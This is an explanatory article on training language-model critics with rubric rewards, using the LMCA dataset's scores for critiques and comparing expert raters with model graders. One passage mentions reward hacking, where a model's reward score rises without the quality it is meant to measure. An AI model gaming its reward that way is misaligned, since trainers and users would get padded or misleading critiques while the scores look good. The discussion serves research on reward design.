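# Rubric and checklist rewards for critiques of open-ended arguments

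## What it means to reward a critique with a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights, for scoring a piece of work. AI developers use rubrics to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. With a rubric reward, a second language model, the grader, sets the number by checking each output against the criteria. This method can be used to train a critic, a model that writes critiques. A critique is a text that tries to show what is wrong with another text, the position, which may be an argument, a claim or a research paper.

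Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of such positions together with expert ratings. One of their positions defends approval voting. A shortened and sharpened version might run:

> A town should elect its mayor by approval voting, where each voter may vote for as many candidates as they like. Voters can then express their preferences honestly and never have to vote strategically.

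Here are two possible critiques of it, the second built around a case from the dataset.

> **A.** A ballot that approves every candidate on the list has no effect on who wins.

> **B.** Voters still have to think strategically. Someone who likes Ann and Bea almost equally and dreads Carl must guess whether Carl can win before deciding whether to approve Bea as well as Ann. So the best ballot always names a single candidate, and approval voting produces the same results as the ordinary system.

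Everything in A is true, but none of it weakens the position. B refutes the only reason given for the position, but ends with a false claim: a voter who thinks Carl might win does better to approve both Ann and Bea. Which should a trainer reward? Most people who wanted help with the argument would probably prefer B. The rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their raters also tends to favor critiques like B. A nitpick can earn full marks for correctness under this rubric, while a wrong claim added to a good critique lowers its score for correctness but usually not for strength (how far the critique refutes what it attacks).

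A trainer can avoid this kind of judgement for computer code by running the program against a test suite, and for arithmetic by using an answer key. Critiques of open-ended arguments have neither. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when no true answer is realistically accessible and there is no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether approval voting is a good system is partly a conceptual question.

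Even an answer key to the conceptual question itself would not be enough, because two critiques can reach the same verdict and differ greatly in quality. Another position in the dataset claims to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three expert raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a report of what somebody believes is a plain fact. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. An answer key that recorded only that the derivation fails would pass both critiques, since both reach that verdict.

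Cooper and colleagues bet that people can judge arguments more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can settle the underlying questions. A rubric reward for critiques depends on the same bet, though a model does most of the judging.

### The training loop

The policy (the model being trained, here the critic) samples several critiques of one position. The grader takes each critique together with the position and returns a verdict on every criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score per critique. An update rule then adjusts the policy to make critiques with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. The process repeats with the next position.

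The usual update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. The older standard, PPO, trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each output with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt. Write *μ* for the mean score of the group and *σ* for the standard deviation of its scores. A critique with score *r* then has the advantage

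$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the probability of a critique with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, GRPO clips the size of each update and penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy has sampled A, B and two more critiques, C and D. C is B without its false last sentence. D contains only the claims that voters will keep voting strategically and that the position ignores the complexities of democracy. The trainer's rubric has four yes-or-no items, worth ten points in total.

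| Critique | Disputes "never strategic" (4) | Gives a case that works (3) | Makes no false claim (2) | Has no padding (1) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | −1.45 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.48 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.26 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.29 |

The mean score is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.259, so training favours C, favours B somewhat less, and discourages the other two. B scores higher than A only because of the weights the trainer chose. If the trainer had given five points to the item on false claims and two to each of the first two items, A would have scored 0.6 and B 0.5.

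A critique's advantage also depends on the other critiques in its group. If B is grouped with three flawless critiques, its score is still 0.8, but its advantage falls to −1.73. This is mostly a good property, since the policy is always learning from the best it can currently do. It becomes a problem when the critiques in a group hardly differ. Four critiques of equal merit might score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 because the grader was inconsistent on one item, and the last would get an advantage of +1.73, more than C got for being right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this bias towards prompts with little variation. It also mentions a proposal to leave out the division, although prompts where only a few attempts succeed then count for less.

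When every critique in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only remaining gradient then comes from the drift penalty. A short checklist is more likely to produce such ties than a fine scale.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same advantage, so training reinforces critique B's false sentence along with its good example. The policy learns to drop the sentence only if versions without it, like C, keep appearing and scoring higher.

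*ActReview* (2026) applies the loop to peer reviews of research papers. The policy writes eight responses per prompt, which are each scored against a rubric that stays fixed throughout training. A response that breaks a hard constraint gets zero, regardless of its other merits.

### Four kinds of reward

The simplest alternative to a rubric is a holistic rating, in which a language model gets the position and the critique and returns a single number, often from 1 to 10. This needs no preparation, but a reader cannot tell from the number why the critique received it. Two critiques may both get a 6, one because it is trivial and the other because it contains a mistake.

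A learned preference model, which most papers call a reward model, also returns a single number, but its standards come from data. Developers collect pairs of outputs, record which one people preferred, and train a network to give the preferred output the higher number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that such models rely on superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. Relying on those features invites reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. The volume is also a serious obstacle for critiques, because they are slow to rate. Raters in the dataset of conceptual arguments took about 5 to 15 minutes over each critique of a short position, so 10,000 ratings would take roughly 800 to 2,500 hours of expert time.

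A task-wide rubric is one set of written criteria used for every position. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes a reward of this type for critiques of a model's draft answers. A judge scores each critique on how specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive it is, and the reward is the average of the six scores.

An instance-specific rubric is written for a single position. The rubric in the table above is instance-specific, since its first item would be useless for any other argument. It is also a checklist, because all its items are yes-or-no questions. Making a rubric instance-specific and making it a checklist are separate choices. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. *Analytic* rubrics score several dimensions,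 while *atomic* ones ask only whether each criterion is met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorts rubrics by scope instead. It treats general principles as a prior distribution over criteria, *P*(*R*), and a rubric for a particular input *x* as a draw from the conditional distribution *P*(*R* | *x*).

An item's scope determines whether the grader or the item's writer has to analyze the argument. With a task-wide item such as "is the critique correct?", the grader has to work out where the "ought" enters Aunt Dahlia's argument. With an instance-specific item such as "does the critique find the 'ought' in the second premise?", the grader has to do little more than read the critique. But the writer must already know where the "ought" enters, and a sound objection that the writer did not foresee gets no credit under that item.

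### Where the method comes from

Researchers had already used plain-language rules as training signals, especially in safety work. Two papers from July 2025 did much to establish the use of rubrics written for each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt from a reference answer. The model being trained wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In relative terms, the best variant beat training on a direct 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than the rubrics written for each prompt.

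The 31% gain on HealthBench needs some care because the evaluation was much like the training. HealthBench is itself scored by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have that problem. In the best variant, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, rather than adding up the items met. The comparison was also with a judge that had no reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues report small but consistent gains over a judge that did have one.

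They pulled these influences apart in a smaller experiment, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The first and third rows are the relevant ones for critiques, because a position seldom comes with a reference critique. The gap between these rows is large.

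*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) presents Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), a method for training models to follow instructions. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a large model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned these into weighted yes-or-no requirements. The same model then graded pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each requirement from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores, and a small program checked whatever code could verify. The better response in each pair became the preferred one for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs instead of using the GRPO loop.

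The comparison tested RLCF against two leading reward models and the same large judge without a checklist, on five benchmarks. Only RLCF improved on the starting model in all five. It raised the score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. The title overstates the case a little, since training with one of the reward models, Skywork, gave a much higher score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8 against 36.2), though it lowered scores on two other benchmarks. The reward models were also clearly better than the checklists at predicting which of two responses people prefer, yet they gave a less dependable training signal, so accuracy at predicting preferences is weak evidence that a grader will make a good reward.

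Both papers rewarded answers. A rubric item for an answer can often specify what the text should contain. For example, one of the medical rubrics includes a recommendation of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and a grader can look for that without weighing anything else. A critique has to be judged against the text it criticizes. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is sensible in general, but the same objection, word for word, becomes nearly irrelevant, as Cooper and colleagues remark, if the position defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

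Their rubric for raters includes a sharper example. The position is that an AI able to remember everything is *potentially* very dangerous. The critique is that remembering everything does not *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and it describes an agent that remembers a great deal and is harmless. The example may be good, but it refutes a claim that isn't part of the position, so the critique gets a fairly high mark for strength and a very low one for centrality (how much the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false). The critique would get full marks on a rubric item that checked only for a convincing counterexample.

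## The qualities of a critique that a rubric can name

The critique about the AI with a perfect memory uses a good example but attacks the wrong target. A rubric can show both only if it has separate scores for the choice of target and the success of the attack. Cooper and colleagues' rubric, probably the most detailed one published for critiques of arguments, uses two of its seven scores for this. Their dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), and it is one of three benchmarks in Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues' (2026) index of how well language models reason about conceptual questions.

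Raters give every critique a number between 0 and 1 on each of the following.

| Score | What the rater asks | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the attacked claims were false? | The position would collapse | The position would lose nothing |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | Completely | Not at all |
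| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? | It has no false claims | Every statement is false |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell what the critique is arguing? | The meaning is reasonably precise | It is nearly impossible to tell |
| Dead weight | How much of the content neither argues, clarifies nor informs? | All of it | None of it |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one issue? | It does | It raises independent issues, even if only two |
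| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense |

A higher score does not always mean a better critique. A high dead-weight score means the critique is padded, and the single-issue score only records whether it makes one point or several. A trainer who averaged the seven scores would reward padding and penalize a critique for making a second good objection.

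The clarity score in this rubric measures whether a patient reader can establish exactly what a text claims, not how easy the text is to read. A dense but rigorous proof generally gets full marks, while a smooth paragraph that could mean several things does not. Cooper and colleagues included the score partly because of obfuscated arguments, a known problem in research on debates between AI systems, where an argument is so tangled that nobody can find its error.

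Dead weight includes sentences such as "the position doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", unless the critique names a complexity and explains why it matters. Complaints about emotional language usually count too, if they don't support a substantive point. Bad arguments and long-windedness do not count as dead weight.

### Why the scores are about arguments

The rubric is based on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that judging is easier still when the rater can see the considerations and objections already raised, and that a single dimension, such as centrality, is sometimes easier to judge than overall quality.

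They find this hard to justify theoretically but offer everyday evidence. Few of the big philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often recognize the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Their own ratings also give the thesis some support. In one case, the raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right, but after discussion they still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

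The thesis is least convincing when an argument consists of little more than its conclusion. For example, if a position depends entirely on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists, a rater scoring the critique's strength and correctness has to take a side.

Thought experiments can have a similar effect. One position in the dataset claims that lack of money does not make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people restricts freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs right after birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second one unfree to walk. Four raters rated the strength of this critique at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and they still disagreed after discussion because they found the comparison compelling to different degrees. People who find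 it compelling probably tend to share the critique's view of freedom already.

Missing context causes more trouble than this in practice. Another position is that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for some particular person, and the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Such views are attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The raters tried to balance the initial appeal against the objections, but did not always strike the same balance. If the position had included the objections, the critique would have had to answer them, and the rating would have been easier.

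### Centrality times strength

The rubric gives centrality and strength a rough meaning in terms of belief. Imagine a reader who starts out fully convinced of a position. A centrality of *p* means that, if the attacked claims turned out to be false, the reader's confidence in the position would fall from 1 to 1 − *p*. A strength of *p* means that the critique lowers the reader's confidence in the attacked claims by that proportion. The product of the two then measures how much of the position the critique refutes:

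$$\text{share of the position refuted} = \text{centrality} \times \text{strength}$$

The rubric has an example in which the arithmetic is simple. A position claims that X has a 50% chance of being true, that Y independently has a 50% chance, and that either of them would establish Z. Z fails only if both fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If somebody shows that X is false, Z depends on Y alone and its probability drops to 50%. The centrality of X is the size of the drop relative to the starting point:

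$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Now suppose a second critique refutes X just as well and also attacks Y, but the attack on Y fails. Z rests entirely on X and Y, so this critique's centrality is 1. Its strength has to be lower, because it refutes only part of what it attacks. Under the rubric, its strength is the centrality it would have had without the failed attack (1/3) divided by its actual centrality (1), which is 1/3.

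| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes X, ignores Y | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Refutes X, attacks Y without success | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Makes X half as likely, ignores Y | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Refutes both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is a check on the method. If the probability of X falls from 50% to 25%, the probability of Z falls from 75% to 62.5%, which is indeed one sixth less.

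The first two critiques do the same damage to the position and get the same product, as Cooper and colleagues intended. A failed objection costs a critique some correctness, but does not take away from what the rest has achieved. (This also means that a critic has little to lose by adding more objections, which matters once a model trains on the score.)

The scores depend heavily on the structure of the position. If Y were certain and X a minor hedge, refuting X would have a centrality close to 0. If Z required both X and Y, refuting X alone would have a centrality of 1. The single-issue score also depends on this structure. When either claim is enough for Z, a critique has to attack both to refute the position, so the two attacks count as one issue. When Z requires both claims, attacks on each count as two issues.

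Multiplying the factors also prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other. The critique about an "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's first premise has a centrality of 1 and a strength of about 0. A flawless objection to an irrelevant detail has a centrality of 0 and a strength of 1. Averaging the factors would give both critiques about 0.5, while multiplying them gives both about 0.

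Each of the two factors is often ambiguous on its own. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion, but the criterion is in fact unimportant. One rater may think the critique attacks the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, so the target is central and the attack is weak. Another may think it attacks the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, in which case the attack succeeds but the target hardly matters. Both readings fit the text of the critique, and the product of the two factors is low either way.

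A real critique of approval voting in the dataset shows raters dividing the credit differently. It is the source of the case of Ann, Bea and Carl, and it objects that voters have to think strategically after all. Four experts gave these scores:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
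| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first two raters disagree about both factors but arrive at almost the same product. The fourth rater's lower opinion of the critique shows in the product.

The centrality is this low because honest voting is only one of several reasons the original position gives for approval voting. Other reasons are that the system is simple, prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote, and encourages a more diverse field. In the shortened version, where honest voting was the only reason, the same objection would have a centrality close to 1.

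Because of the ambiguity, Cooper and colleagues do not try to settle disagreements about centrality alone or strength alone, and they compare model graders with experts only on the product of the two. The same caution would make sense for a reward, because rewarding centrality by itself would reward the critic for attacking the main claim whether or not its objections had any force.

### Correctness and importance

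All four experts gave the approval-voting critique a correctness score of at least 0.96, but none gave it more than 0.35 overall. The scores for the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument look quite different. Each cell lists scores from the same three raters in the same order.

| Score | Finds an "ought" in the first premise | Finds an "ought" in the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
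| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The second critique explains that the conclusion follows only if Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to do, and that this is a moral claim. The first critique has the same target and is just as clear and brief. A grader who could not follow the derivation could still score both critiques correctly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, but would not know which one was worth reading.

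In this pair, the critique with higher correctness also has higher strength, because each critique makes only one objection. The two can differ when a critique contains more. If nine tenths of a critique is wrong arguments and the rest is one sound refutation, it should generally get the same product as the refutation alone, though its correctness will be very low. The exception is an addition that changes the meaning of what came before. For example, if a critique makes a good point and then illustrates it with an example that suggests its author meant something else, a rater may lower the strength.

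Correctness is also less mechanical than "the proportion of true statements" sounds. Both critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument begin by conceding that the argument is valid. That is true, so the first critique is not wrong in every statement, yet two of the three raters gave it a 0. They were presumably following the instruction to weight errors by their significance to the critique, and the concession is a small part of it. (The third rater also combined a correctness of 0 with a strength of 0.1, although the rubric rules that out.)

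When raters are unsure whether a claim is true, they enter the probability that it is. They should check mathematical claims when practical, but they may make an uninformed guess about empirical claims that are hard to verify. The correctness score for a critique full of statistics may therefore mostly reflect how plausible the statistics sound.

Scientists judging reviews of research papers have found a similar gap between correctness and importance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if they rated it above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for the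 criticism.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The human reviewers would rank first in this table under a reward for correctness alone and last under a reward for significance alone. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the humans is statistically significant. The format may explain part of the models' advantage in the significance of their criticisms. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average, so the models had more reason to leave out minor points such as typos.

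The two sets of criteria measure slightly different things. Kim and colleagues count a criticism as correct if its main point is correct, so critique B of approval voting would probably pass despite its false last sentence. They also do not rate the significance of an incorrect criticism, whereas under the other set, the failed attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise gets full marks for centrality.

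The biggest difference is in what makes a criticism important. Centrality measures how much the criticism would damage the position, while significance measures how much it would improve the paper. One human reviewer asked whether the authors would recommend combining their method with more exact techniques for electron correlation, since that could be an important application. A suggestion like this might improve a paper a good deal, but it doesn't challenge the position, so it would earn hardly any credit under LMCA's rubric. A trainer who wants a critic to help authors revise would need a different rubric item from one who wants to find out whether a claim holds up under criticism.

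### Objections that earn little or nothing

Several of the rubric's rules deal with sentences that a critic could write without thinking about the position. If a critic says only that the position does not justify its claims, the critique should generally get a strength of 0, because the same sentence fits any position. If the position is very long and the critic names the unsupported claim, the strength may be somewhat higher, but it should stay low unless the claim is obviously suspect or the critic gives reasons for doubting it. Critiques in which the critic argues that a claim is false should generally do much better.

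This distinction affects only strength. "X is assumed, but may not be true" and "X is assumed, but is false" attack the same point, so they get the same centrality score.

Appeals to authority earn no strength either. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical, then "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a 0 for strength unless an argument comes with it. The sentence can still do well on the other components. Its centrality is 1 because it attacks the conclusion, and it is clear. Its correctness could be 1, depending on what most philosophers think. It isn't dead weight, since the rubric counts a bad argument as an attempt at an argument. Only the strength score shows that the critique is worthless.

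A critique that only disagrees should also get a low score. If the position is that 10% is not many people, replying "actually, 10% is quite a lot" adds nothing unless the critique explains why 10% is a lot in this context.

Some objections are specific and true but "priced in", which means that anyone who would write the position already knows them. For example, if someone recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that policies can have downsides has a strength of 0. Often, whether an objection is priced in is harder to judge. In one case, the position is that the state should make every residential district match the ethnic proportions of the country, by relocating households if necessary, and the critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. This could be a serious objection, or anyone who proposes forced relocation may have already decided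 that equality matters more. Four raters gave the critique strengths of 0.50, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.45, and overall scores of 0.45, 0.13, 0.70 and 0.40. This was one of the few large disagreements in a shared test set that remained after discussion.

The rule about priced-in points is slightly at odds with another rule, that raters should not mark a critique down because they already knew it and should imagine a reader who has not yet thought of any critiques. Together, the rules require raters to imagine someone who is new to the objections but knows everything a defender of the position would find obvious.

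Raters should read positions fairly literally. If a position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extreme candidates has a centrality of 0, because the position doesn't include the claim that the system is better overall. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading that is worst for the critique. To score well, a critique often has to refute more than one reading, which is sensible because a critic could otherwise pick whichever reading is easiest to attack.

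### Older ways of dividing argument quality

Researchers in computational argumentation, the part of language processing that deals with arguments, had been dividing argument quality into dimensions for years before LMCA. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 survey that organized the field's theories and methods under 15 notions of quality, grouped as logical, rhetorical and dialectical. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) turned these into questions for language models that compare two arguments.

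- Logical quality, or cogency: are the premises acceptable, do they bear on the conclusion, and are they enough to justify it?
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: can the argument persuade its audience, through credibility, emotional appeal, clear language, a fitting tone and good arrangement?
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: does the argument help to resolve a disagreement, partly by answering counterarguments?

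LMCA's strength score corresponds roughly to cogency. Centrality is a kind of relevance, but to someone else's conclusion, so it has no exact counterpart in a scheme for arguments that stand alone. Answering counterarguments affects only the overall score, which cannot reach 0.5 if there is an extremely obvious response to the critique.

LMCA differs most sharply from the rhetorical group, where a speaker's credibility and an audience's emotions count towards effectiveness, because it gives no credit for either. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets, found particular interest in rhetorical effectiveness, probably because it is useful in practice and because people on debate websites already rate how persuasive each other's arguments are. Those ratings are plentiful, but a critic trained on them would learn to persuade people.

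*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* treats argument quality as unavoidably subjective, so that one argument can have several valid assessments, and recommends that researchers preserve the differences between raters instead of merging them into one answer. Cooper and colleagues also keep the original ratings, but they discuss large differences and revise a rating when somebody has overlooked something. Their approach seems right for Aunt Dahlia's premises, where a rater who disagreed would be making a mistake. For the comparison between the two people without legs, it is harder to say that either the rater who gave 0.30 or the one who gave 0.83 was wrong. A reward still has to be a single number, so a trainer has to choose between the two ratings or average them.

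### What the scores leave to judgement

Six of the seven scores each cover one part of the judgement, and the seventh is an overall score with no fixed formula. Raters start from the product of centrality and strength, then adjust for insight, clarity, precision, errors and irrelevant material. The downward adjustment is larger in the rubric's examples. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while bad writing and errors might lower a perfect refutation from 1 to 0.5.

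The experts seem to adjust very little in the five critiques discussed above. Across the 18 ratings of these critiques, the overall score never differs from the product by more than 0.09. The rater who found only about a third of the critique about freedom correct still gave it an overall score of 0.35, slightly above the product of 0.30. Five examples are too few to be sure, especially since the raters found all of them clear and free of dead weight, which left little to adjust for. But they suggest that a trainer could replace the overall score with the product for many critiques and lose little. This would go wrong for muddled or padded critiques, which models often write.

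Tests of graders nevertheless focus mostly on the overall score. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports a model's result on LMCA as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. A grader could do well on this measure even if it couldn't distinguish poor critiques that are trivial from those that are false.

Insight has no score of its own, and raters consider it only when they set the overall score. The rule on priced-in points lowers the strength of an objection that every defender of the position already knows. Otherwise, an objection from a first-year textbook gets the same strength as one that nobody has thought of before, if they refute the position equally well. Kim and colleagues do not score insight separately either. Their highest level of significance is for "an insightful concern" that would meaningfully improve the paper, so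 a reviewer who points out that an essential control experiment is missing may get the top mark for something that any competent reader would have noticed.

A rubric item for insight seems hard to write. A grader can compare a critique with the position it addresses, but whether an objection is insightful depends on what other people have already said about the question and on how hard the objection was to find. Without such an item, the component scores give a critic in training no reason to look for a new objection when a familiar one would refute the position equally well.

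## How closely experts and model graders agree about a critique

A trainer has to check a model grader against human ratings, but the human ratings are uncertain too. If two careful experts give the same critique scores of 0.4 and 0.6, it is hard to say a grader is wrong to give it 0.5. Agreement between experts therefore limits how accurate anyone can show a grader to be, and how much a grader can learn from their ratings.

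Most of the ratings in LMCA come from one person. In the 2025 version, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Four of these six raters also wrote the paper that introduces the dataset, so they knew the rubric better than an outsider. Newly hired philosophers using the same rubric would probably agree less.

### Measuring a disagreement

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted loss. For each critique, they take the absolute difference between the two raters on each score, then compute a weighted average of these differences. The overall score has a weight of 50%, the product of centrality and strength 20%, clarity and correctness 10% each, and dead weight and single issue 5% each. The loss ranges from 0, for identical ratings, to 1.

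If the human rater gave a critique a clarity score below 0.5, the loss counts only clarity and the overall score, weighted equally, because a strength score means little when the rater could not tell what the critique was arguing. Because this rule uses clarity scores from only one set of ratings, that set has to serve as the reference, and swapping the two sets can change the loss slightly.

Two critiques from the last section show how the loss reflects disagreement between experts. Two of the experts who rated the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise differed only in their correctness scores (0 and 0.2), which gives a loss of 0.02. The two who disagreed most about the critique about the people without legs gave it overall scores of 0.35 and 0.78. They also differed on strength, correctness and clarity, and their loss is about 0.40.

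### The rating test

To see how well experts agree, six people rated critiques from a shared set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Four rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed their differences for 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and some more in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the position and the critique, not just because others disagreed.

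The average of everyone's final ratings then served as the best available answer. The table gives the loss against this average, with the range across raters.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the full set, ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, were further from the average than any expert's first ratings. On the smaller set, they were about as far from it as the least accurate expert's. Both samples are small, and some of the experts' figures on the smaller set are uncertain by as much as 0.073. The comparison also favors the experts a little, because the average includes their own final ratings but not GPT-5's.

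The discussion clearly brought the experts closer to agreement, but one of them may have improved almost as much by rechecking her own ratings beforehand. Before Emery Cooper saw the other experts' ratings, she went back over the vast majority of her own. This lowered her loss from 0.123 to 0.077, already close to the range the group reached after its meetings. She could see the best model graders' ratings while she did this, but felt that they helped very little compared with looking again. A good part of the initial disagreement was therefore probably oversight, which a second reading can remove.

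Her first ratings may have had more room for improvement than the others' because she did not know which critiques were in the test and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The other raters usually knew which critiques were in the test and rated them at about the same time.

GPT-5 also scored better when it was compared with better human ratings. Its loss on the 52 critiques was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.169 against the final average, so some of its apparent error came from errors in the first ratings. For the same reason, a trainer who tests a grader against quick single ratings will tend to underestimate its accuracy.

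### Why the experts disagreed

Large differences arose most often because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Some raters also disagreed about whether a line of argument was basically right. Large differences in correctness ratings were often less serious, because the raters had only misjudged by eye what proportion of the claims were true. They usually settled these differences quickly.

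Differences of interpretation were the hardest to settle. One position in the dataset is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld, one of the raters, about self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who, where or when one is). The post can be read as arguing that such beliefs matter even to someone with pragmatist sympathies, or as having several conclusions, including that pragmatism is compelling. A critique of its pragmatist starting point weakens the post much more on the second reading, so the critique's centrality depends on which reading a rater chooses.

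Vague critiques cause a related problem. When a critique hints at a good objection that the rater already has in mind, it is hard to tell whether the objection is in the critique or the rater supplied it. This is especially common in critiques written by language models. A model sometimes makes a correct point and then adds an explanation or example that gets the point wrong, and the raters disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that can only be refuted at some length, since a rater is less likely to read a sophisticated argument into a few vague sentences.

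Raters also disagreed because they made different assumptions about background knowledge and about which objections a position already took into account, as the critiques about the deaf child and ethnic relocation showed. A longer position would help with both, because it could also show which objections its author had considered. Conflicting intuitions caused much less disagreement than conflicting interpretations, although a different group of raters might have had more varied intuitions.

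After discussion, the raters were within 0.3 of each other in the vast majority of cases where they had started far apart. Three disagreements stayed large. Two were about critiques from the last section (the comparison between the two people without legs and the objection to forced relocation). In the third, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

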